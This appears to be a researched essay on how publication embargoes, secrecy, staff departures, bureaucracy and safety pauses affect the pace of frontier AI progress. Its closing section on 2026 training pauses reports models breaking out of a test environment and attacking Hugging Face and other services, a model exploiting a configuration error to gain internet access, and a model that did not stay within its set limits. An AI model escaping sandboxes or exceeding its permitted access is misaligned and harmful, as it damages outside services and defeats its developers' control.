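The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it obvious that companies could lose business by publishing their research. *The Washington Post* reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. A month later, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*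 that by early 2024 leading companies were asking staff to keep their results secret. Anthropic still published its safety research but withheld findings about how to make models more capable.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind, by then Google's main AI laboratory, had further tightened its publication rules. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

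DeepMind withheld papers to protect its methods, but it also held back papers that showed Google's models doing badly or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper for general use now.

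DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. According to the summary of its defence in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company was balancing its commitment to publishing against its strategic and competitive interests.

Other companies also disclose little. Fudan University, citing the Stanford report, says that 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without training code and only four were fully open-source. An index of how much developers disclose about their models rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, but Stanford HAI reports that companies became less transparent the following year.

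### How much secrecy could slow the frontier

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's new publication rules would hold back technological progress, and she doubted that the company would release something like AlphaFold as readily under them. She offered no data, and AlphaFold is a weak example because the reported embargo covers strategic work on generative AI.

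Since a company can still use its own secret methods, the frontier slows only because each company has to do without its rivals' recent ones. Suppose that a leading company finds a share *s* of all algorithmic progress itself and learns the rest after a delay of *d* months. Its algorithms are then (1 − *s*) × *d* months behind where full sharing would have put them. To get the lag of the frontier, multiply by the share of total growth that algorithms supply:

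lag = (1 − *s*) × *d* × 0.41

With four equally productive companies, *s* is a quarter, and a six-month embargo puts the frontier 1.8 months behind. The lag does not grow if researchers can keep finding ideas without knowing their rivals' latest work, because after the first six months the rivals' methods arrive at their old rate.

Embargoes slow progress more if each important idea builds on the previous one. Suppose the next idea takes 12 months once a team has learned of the last, and three times out of four the last idea came from another company. A six-month embargo then lengthens the average time between ideas from 12 months to 16.5. Algorithmic progress slows by 27% and frontier progress by 11% for as long as the embargoes continue.

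| Delay before rivals can use a method | Lag if ideas are independent | Slowdown if each idea builds on the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.6 months | 5% |
| 4 months | 1.2 months | 8% |
| 6 months | 1.8 months | 11% |

Both calculations assume that every company keeps every method secret and that nobody discovers the same thing independently. In practice, rivals repeat each other's work, which wastes effort but shortens the time a secret gives a company an advantage. If a tenth of all research effort went into rediscovering what another company already knew, and progress fell in proportion, the frontier would slow by about 4%. Diminishing returns to research would make that loss smaller.

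Permanent secrecy could do more harm than an embargo, because a company may not see what its discovery is good for. Albergotti gives the example of RISC, a simpler design for computer processors that IBM came up with in 1975 and set aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley learned of it five years later and spent years developing it with government money, and RISC processors now run nearly every smartphone.

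The same could have happened with the transformer, since OpenAI saw sooner than Google how well it worked for generating text at large scale. OpenAI's first GPT model appeared a year after the transformer paper. A six-month embargo on the paper would have delayed that model by at most six months. If Google had never published the paper, the delay might have been much longer.

### Why secrecy might speed up progress

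Secrecy also encourages research, because a company has less reason to pay for new methods if rivals can copy them immediately and take part of the reward. Keeping a method secret for some months lets the company sell a better model than anyone else, and investors may then give it more money for chips and researchers.

The extra investment needed to make up for the loss depends on how ideas build on each other. If ideas are independent, a four-month delay leaves algorithms three months behind. Developers could offset this with a one-time increase of about a third in training compute, which is small when training compute grows fivefold every year. If each idea builds on the last, the same delay would require compute to grow 6.2-fold a year instead of fivefold to keep the frontier on its old path. Secrecy alone seems unlikely to attract that much extra money every year, since companies also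 compete on brand, price and access to chips, none of which depends on secret methods.

Secret methods also seem to account for only a small part of companies' advantage, because Mertens and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 14% of the variation in scores. Their data end in March 2025, before DeepMind's stricter rules became public, and secret methods may have become more valuable since then.

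### How long secrets last

The performance of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long companies can keep an advantage. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Most of their developers have less compute than the leading American companies, so the gap should be much larger if closed companies kept many valuable secrets for years.

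The four-month gap does not directly measure how long a secret lasts. Developers can copy some of a closed model's ability through distillation without learning how the original company achieved it. They also make their own discoveries, such as the five DeepSeek methods on Barnett's list. Both could keep the gap short even if no secret ever leaked.

The gap is also measured from a model's release, which may come months after the model finished training. The Anthropic model was still unreleased more than three months after its training ended. If an open-weight developer needed another four months after the release to match such a model, it would be at least seven months behind the company's internal work. Other leading companies can probably catch up sooner, because they have more compute and hire each other's staff.

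Staff who change employers are not allowed to copy documents, but they take with them their knowledge of which experiments failed and which methods were worth scaling up. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain enforces them within limits, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that DeepMind had kept some of its British staff from working for rivals for up to a year.

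A ban on publishing the transformer might have achieved little in the long run, because researchers who leave a company take what they know with them. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017. One of its eight authors left Google that year, and all eight had left by 2023. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later returned to help lead Google's Gemini models and then moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

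### Restricted genes and mice

Economists have measured the effect of openness more carefully in biology, where they could compare restricted and unrestricted discoveries of the same kind. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) made this comparison for human genes. Celera, a private company, sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It charged for commercial use of its data until the public project sequenced the same genes, at most two years later. Williams found that Celera's genes led to 20 to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes that had always been public. The gap remained even after the data became free.

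If the same loss applied to AI methods under embargo, and half of all algorithmic progress built on methods from other companies, algorithmic growth would fall by 10 to 15% and the frontier would slow by 4 to 6%. These figures are probably too high. Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on public ones instead, in which case total research fell by less than the gap between the two groups. Celera's restrictions also lasted up to four times as long as DeepMind's embargo. But they were milder in one respect, since researchers could see Celera's data if they accepted its terms, while nobody outside DeepMind can read an embargoed paper.

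Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and three colleagues studied the opposite change in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with the chemical company DuPont that made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. Papers building on those mice then increased relative to papers building on other engineered mice. Much of the increase came from researchers who were new to the mice and from new lines of research.

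The result suggests that secrecy reduces the variety of later work as well as its amount. In AI, the people with the least access to company secrets are mostly academics and small developers. If academics are also somewhat more likely to try unusual ideas, as Liang and Zhao and their colleagues found, embargoes keep new methods from the group most likely to take them in a new direction. The loss would appear years later and be very hard to trace to a withheld paper.

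Exclusive rights do not always have this effect. In later work, Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared human genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that the patents had no measurable effect on follow-on research. A patent makes an invention public and restricts only its use, so other researchers can still learn from it. A secret training method is closer to Celera's restricted database.

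As with academic incentives, Epoch's current trend already includes most of the slowdown from secrecy, because Google and OpenAI were keeping important work secret before the period it covers. The trend would need adjusting only if companies became more secretive or returned to openness. For example, if typical delays doubled from two months to four, the table implies an extra lag of about 0.6 months, or a further slowdown of about 4% when each idea builds on the last.

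### DeepMind's hiring and departures

Secrecy may also hurt the company that imposes it, if researchers who want to publish go elsewhere. Figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, seem to fit this idea. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the firm's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, based on public information from August 2026.

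DeepMind made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

DeepMind's research and engineering staff still grew by about 27% a year, while OpenAI's grew by 97% and Anthropic's by 152%, both from much smaller bases. Their growth would have reduced DeepMind's share of hires even if DeepMind had remained just as attractive to recruits.

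Zeki also reports a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems at DeepMind, because specialists in those areas made up 19.2% of the people who left over the past 12 months and only 15.6% of those who joined. But two people joined for each one who left, so about 31 specialists arrived for every 19 who left. DeepMind may still have lost more experienced people than it gained, but these percentages do not measure experience.

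Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive to people who care about research. This is plausible. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory but then had to build products for Google.

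However, the timing is weak evidence that the embargo caused the decline. The two ratios are more than three years apart, so they cannot show whether the decline began before or after the embargo. Many other things also changed in that period. Current and former staff mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their stock-market listings, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the race, which probably grew when Gemini 3.5 Pro missed two release dates, as reported in Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

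Where people went after leaving also suggests that publishing was not their main motive. Of those who left DeepMind in the past 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, which withholds its findings on capabilities, and 14% went to OpenAI, which discloses little about its best models. Meta published more than its rivals in 2024, yet its ratio of arrivals to departures in 2025 was also low. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish would more likely have chosen a university.

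A better test would compare DeepMind teams whose papers fall under the embargo with teams whose papers don't, before and after the change. Zeki's figures by field allow a crude version of this comparison. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, where the embargo should matter less, and lost ground in language models. But rivals were also bidding hardest for language-model experts, so the same pattern would have appeared without an embargo. The publication explanation also fits the AlphaFold team poorly. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left, even though they worked on biology. Google had also moved many of the team to other projects.

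Even if the rules drove researchers away, frontier AI development would not necessarily have slowed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hired 60% of the researchers who left, so most of those researchers still work on advanced AI with plenty of compute. Their departure may have hurt Google while giving its rivals knowledge that the embargo was supposed to protect.

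## Bureaucracy inside AI companies and the response of rivals

Like the loss of researchers to a rival, bureaucracy that delays one company's model may not slow overall AI progress much, because another company may reach the same level a few weeks later. Three delays at Google and Meta show whether bureaucracy caused each one and how quickly rivals moved ahead.

| Company | What it delayed | For how long | Main causes | Who moved ahead |
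|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021–2023 | Public release of the LaMDA chatbot | 22 months from announcement to public release | Fear of bad publicity, caution about harm, protection of search | OpenAI |
| Meta, 2025–2026 | A model close to the frontier | A year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark | Weak technical results, then repeated reorganisation | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google later cancelled | About three and a half months until a replacement came out | Late start on coding, disappointing training, overlapping teams | OpenAI, Anthropic |

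### Google's LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the announcement, Google warned of misuse and of biased or misleading answers, according to *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023). In August 2022, Google let the public try a limited version through an app. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* reports that, according to a former Google engineer, the company planned a full release for the end of that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT before then, on 30 November.

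In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, told Kantrowitz that Google delayed releasing the chatbot mainly because its leaders worried about publicity and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into praising Hitler in 2016. Nemade is convinced that Google would not have released LaMDA if OpenAI had not forced it to.

Google also had business reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if the answer caused harm. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethics team until Google fired her, doubts that ethics researchers were the obstacle. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they were lucky to be invited to a meeting, and that Google moved slowly because it had too little to gain from risking its reputation.

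The speed of Google's response supports her view. Within two months of ChatGPT's release, Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing potential harms, according to *The New York Times*. It opened its chatbot Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, to the public in March 2023. Google needed less than four months to release a chatbot once its executives wanted one, so the reviews probably explain only a small part of the 22 months.

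### Whether LaMDA's delay held back capability

Google's delay in releasing LaMDA held back a product much more than it held back research. In the spring of 2022, while LaMDA was still unreleased, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling rule and Google presented PaLM, a model three times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI's research did not depend on LaMDA either. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT.

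Releasing a model can still improve later ones, because users supply information a laboratory lacks. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the technology behind ChatGPT was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that two years of human feedback had given OpenAI a real advantage. OpenAI got much of that feedback without a mass audience. For the method it published in early 2022, it paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, mostly to requests that customers had sent to its earlier models. Google could have hired contractors too, but would have had fewer real requests to give them.

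A more important effect may have come through investment. ChatGPT's success persuaded companies to spend far more on AI, and a successful LaMDA release by Google might have done the same earlier. If this spending caused the entire rise in pace on Epoch's index, from 8 to 15 points a year, and LaMDA had set it off ten months before ChatGPT did, the index would have gained almost 6 extra points, or about five months of progress at the faster pace.

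The true figure is probably far lower. Reasoning models explain some of the faster pace, and LaMDA might not have impressed the public. O'Brien reports that the novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant Google had built on LaMDA and soon found it of little use. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, and few people cared. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring because Meta had made it safe.

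### Meta's reorganisation in 2025

Meta's employees also had to get approval before launching a product or publishing research. They answered questions about how people might misinterpret the work, and public relations staff and compliance experts reviewed some projects. By January 2023, employees were circulating memos urging the company to approve AI work faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

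Meta fell badly behind two years later, with the Llama 4 models of April 2025. Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two released, scores 130.5 on Epoch AI's index, about the level Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached ten months earlier. In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the largest model, Behemoth, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The approval process cannot explain that delay, because Meta did not yet have a finished model good enough to approve.

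Meta reorganised its AI groups repeatedly in 2025. In May it separated product work from research on its main models. At the end of June it created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who joined as part of Meta's $14 billion investment in his company, Scale AI. In August it divided the new organisation into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 jobs. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, so Meta's managers evidently thought bureaucracy was slowing the company.

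The new organisation's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and scores 154.6, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached four months earlier. Meta's lag therefore fell from about ten months to four, although Scout's small size exaggerates the improvement. Simpler decision-making may have helped, but Meta also spent heavily on chips and hiring researchers from its rivals, and the scores do not measure these effects separately.

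Frontier progress did not visibly slow while Meta was rebuilding. The frontier rose 14.2 points between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, almost exactly the rate in Epoch's long-run trend.

### DeepMind in 2026

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and by 10 August Nolan counted three missed deadlines. On 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations.

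On 30 September, Google presented a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, and said it no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro (The Business Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*). Developers and businesses worldwide got access to Argon in mid-October (CNA, *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*).

Bureaucracy was one of several causes of the delay to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. Ten current and former employees described it to Bloomberg, whose reporting is summarized in The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were all building AI coding tools, and this internal competition slowed them down. Engineers also competed for computing power. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed for faster work on AI coding, but rival factions and engineers who thought people should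 still write important code got in his way. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* adds that projects had several layers of stakeholders, but it draws on the same Bloomberg story and is not separate confirmation.

Google had also chosen the wrong priority. Engineers told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company concentrated on protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals worked on coding and agents. A company without bureaucracy could have made the same mistake, but bureaucracy may have made it harder to correct. One engineer said that months pass before a company notices such an error, and that catching up then "becomes political".

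Google's technical results also disappointed after it changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve the model's coding. According to Fortune, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on its smaller Flash models. These technical problems are the main difference from LaMDA, which was working years before Google released it.

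Burnout and departures probably prolonged the delay more than they caused it. Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left in June, when the Pro model had already missed the May conference where some people had expected it. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), about half a dozen current and former employees blamed low morale for part of the delay. Google denies this and says fewer of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

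These reports don't break down the delay by cause, and most of their sources were anonymous and frustrated. If bureaucracy caused a quarter to a half of the three-and-a-half-month delay, which is a guess, it delayed Google by one to two months.

OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead of Google in the meantime. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, less than a point behind the leader. In May, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 154.9, but the top score had risen to 161.3. Google's lag behind the frontier had grown from about three weeks to more than five months.

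Google then closed most of the gap with one model, Gemini 4 Argon. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The new management deserves little of the credit, because Google said it had started training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped aside.

### What happens to the frontier when one company is late

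If three companies would reach the next level of capability in months 4, 5 and 6, the frontier would reach it in month 4, when the first company does. How much a three-month delay would slow the frontier depends on which companies are delayed.

| Companies delayed by three months | Company A | Company B | Company C | Frontier arrives | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 6 | Month 4 | 0 |
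| B only | 4 | 8 | 6 | Month 4 | 0 |
| A only | 7 | 5 | 6 | Month 5 | 1 month |
| A and B | 7 | 8 | 6 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| All three | 7 | 8 | 9 | Month 7 | 3 months |

If a delay of length *d* affects only the leading company, and the next company is *g* behind it, then

delay to the frontier = the smaller of *d* and *g*.

A forecaster who does not know which of the three companies is ahead has to average the effect of a delay over all of them. A three-month delay at one company, picked at random, delays the frontier by a third of a month on average.

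Rivals cannot make up for a delay at the leading company if they are far behind it. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 was the best model for 352 days after its release in March 2023, so a three-month delay at OpenAI would have delayed that level of capability by as long. Chinese developers could not usually have made up for such a delay at American companies either. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

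Rivals also can't protect the frontier from the leader's delay if they depend on the leader's results. Suppose B needs one month after studying A's model to reach the new level, and C needs two. If A is three months late, B and C reach that level in months 8 and 9, and the frontier advances three months late even though the original delay affected only A. A publication embargo can create the same dependence.

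Rivals react to each other, but the calculation also assumes that each keeps to its own dates. After Google took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI declared a code red of its own, as Nolan recalls, and retook the lead 23 days later. If Gemini 3 had been late, OpenAI might have hurried less.

Assuming fixed dates also hides the effect of a recurring friction. Economists often model a patent race by giving each company a monthly chance of success that doesn't change with how long it has been trying. Suppose four equal companies compete and bureaucracy permanently lowers one company's monthly chance by 20%. The combined chance falls by 5%, so each new level of capability takes about 5% longer to reach. Competition removes most of the slowdown in this model, but the rest recurs at every level, so it reduces the rate of progress.

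### Changes of lead since 2024

Leads became much shorter after GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure measures how long a model led, but some models lost the lead to another model from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini. The formula requires the time until a different company reached the same score, which can be calculated from the published scores and release dates.

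| Record model | Release | First rival to match it | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 103 days |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
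| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (0.3 points lower) | 9 June 2026 | 47 days |

If each record-setting company had been late while its rivals kept to their dates, a one-month delay would have held the frontier back by 29 days on average, a three-month delay by 59 days and a six-month delay by 61 days. Rivals would therefore have made up almost none of a one-month delay, about a third of a three-month delay and two-thirds of a six-month delay.

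A delay at any company other than OpenAI would have mattered far less, because OpenAI set six of the seven records. If Google alone had been three months late throughout this period, the other record would have come 23 days later.

These gaps are rough because some score differences are smaller than the index's error. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower. If the two count as equal, the average effect of a three-month delay falls from 59 days to 49. Release dates can also overstate how far behind a rival was.

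The overall trend held while first Meta and then Google fell behind. This fits the argument that rivals make up for delays at a single company, although a loss of 5 to 10% would not have shown up in the index. The trend already includes the effects of ordinary bureaucracy, as it does those of academic incentives and secrecy, so a forecaster should lower a forecast for bureaucracy only if more companies than usual are struggling, or if the leader is.

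### Races and the quality of research

Competition can also speed up the companies that are not delayed. The best measurement of this comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records dates for each project and a score for how well each structure fits the experimental data.

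Researchers predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract from facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Scientists were 60% more likely to race each other for structures near the top of this ranking than for those near the bottom. They finished the top-ranked structures more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

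Important proteins might also score lower because they are harder to work out. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups that were tasked with adding varied structures to the archive and cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as a protein's importance rose, as one would expect if racing caused much of the decline. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several sciences said they would work faster and make fewer checks when told that a project was very competitive.

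Other scientists later recovered most of the lost quality, but this nearly always required a new experiment, costing about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Rushing therefore produced a first version sooner but made a good version more expensive.

The same trade-off in AI depends on how often hurried work fails. Suppose a careful development cycle takes six months and a hurried one takes five, but a share *p* of hurried cycles fail and must be restarted. The hurried company then needs 5/(1 − *p*) months on average, which is less than six if fewer than one in six hurried cycles fail.

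Poor quality probably wastes less time in AI than in biology. Developers replace their models every few months, so a weakness in one model rarely lasts, and a rival can take the lead if a hurried training run fails. Flaws in things that a company reuses, such as training code, data and internal tests, waste more time because they affect every later model until somebody finds them. Competition does not always lower standards. Google was under heavy pressure in the summer of 2026 and still discarded its weak candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

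### Duplicated work and divided resources

Competition also wastes effort, which could outweigh the protection it gives against delays at one company. Competitors repeat each other's work, partly because nobody announces failed experiments. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that structural biology teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Most races therefore produced nearly the same result twice. AI companies have an even stronger reason to finish their work after a rival has, since they cannot sell the rival's model.

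Departures also divide talent among more companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that leading Google researchers left in the year or so before January 2023 to start companies such as Character.AI, Adept and Inflection AI. None of the three built a leading model, and in 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft hired their founders and many of their staff. Some able people therefore spent two or three years training models behind the frontier.

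Competition may slow progress most by dividing compute among companies. If four equal companies merged and put all their training compute into one run, that run would be four times as large as any of them could do alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.5 index points per unit of ln(compute), so the frontier would advance by about 9 points, or nearly eight months of progress.

That gain would come only once, while competition affects how fast compute grows every year. If the merged company's training compute grew 4x a year instead of 5x, it would lose its advantage after about six years, or in less than three if growth fell to 3x. Companies buy chips on this scale partly because they fear falling behind, so slower growth after a merger is plausible.

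A merged company would also have no rival to make up for its delays, so every month it lost to bureaucracy would delay the frontier by a month. It would have less reason to hurry, too. Google kept LaMDA from the general public until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

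## Safety reviews and training pauses

Competition should erode safety checks more easily than any other institutional friction. A company that waits for a safety review loses time and perhaps customers, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A rival that skips the review can take the lead. If safety checks still delay research at the leading companies, competition removes friction less reliably than proponents of the competitive argument assume.

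### Delays to release, internal use and training

A safety check can delay a model's release to customers, the developer's own use of the model, or the training of its successor. Delaying a release has little direct effect on research, since the company can already use the model itself. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, four months of progress is almost 5 points, so the best published score could have been that far below the best existing model's.

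Delaying a model's internal use slows research, and this matters more as AI systems do more of the work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It paused any internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI still had many research jobs to move to more secure systems.

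A halt in training has the most direct effect, because it postpones the next model itself.

### Where competition weakened the checks

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous capabilities. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI said automated tests had made its checks more efficient.

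This is good evidence that competition shortens reviews before release, but weaker evidence about the pace of research, since OpenAI could use GPT-4 internally during those six months. The gain in speed also comes only once, because a company that has cut its review from six months to a week can save at most another week on later models.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A record on Epoch's index typically lasted only about seven weeks, so Anthropic could rarely have been sure that it had such a lead.

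The old promise would have been a poor basis for predicting what Anthropic did next. Within a year of dropping it, the company paused part of its training and then postponed its next model.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Developers use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The first large pause came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

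| Company | What stopped | Start | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks its models practise on in RL | April | About a month |
| OpenAI | RL on its newest models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | After the July attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | RL on higher-risk tasks | Around August | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
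| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | At least six weeks |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's first pause and acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI continued smaller training runs while the largest was on hold. Some small experimental runs were still on hold when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. It released Astra two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records.

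On 14 August, Anthropic argued that the safeguards in its 186-page risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work. A model in training had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and had not verified the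 repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the September pause, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. The series continued, and GPT-6.2 Astra was near the top of Epoch's index by late 2026.

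On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to better protect it against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic may extend the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue in the meantime and that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work.

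Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. But the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, although Anthropic is the only source for its exact length.

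### Why companies paused despite the race

Competition for staff can make AI companies more cautious, even when competition for customers does not. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left.

Amodei makes a similar argument from Anthropic's experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. His evidence is anecdotal, and thezvi suspects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job.

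Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the November delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day and many funds had to buy the shares. Anthropic also had new products to sell, having released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

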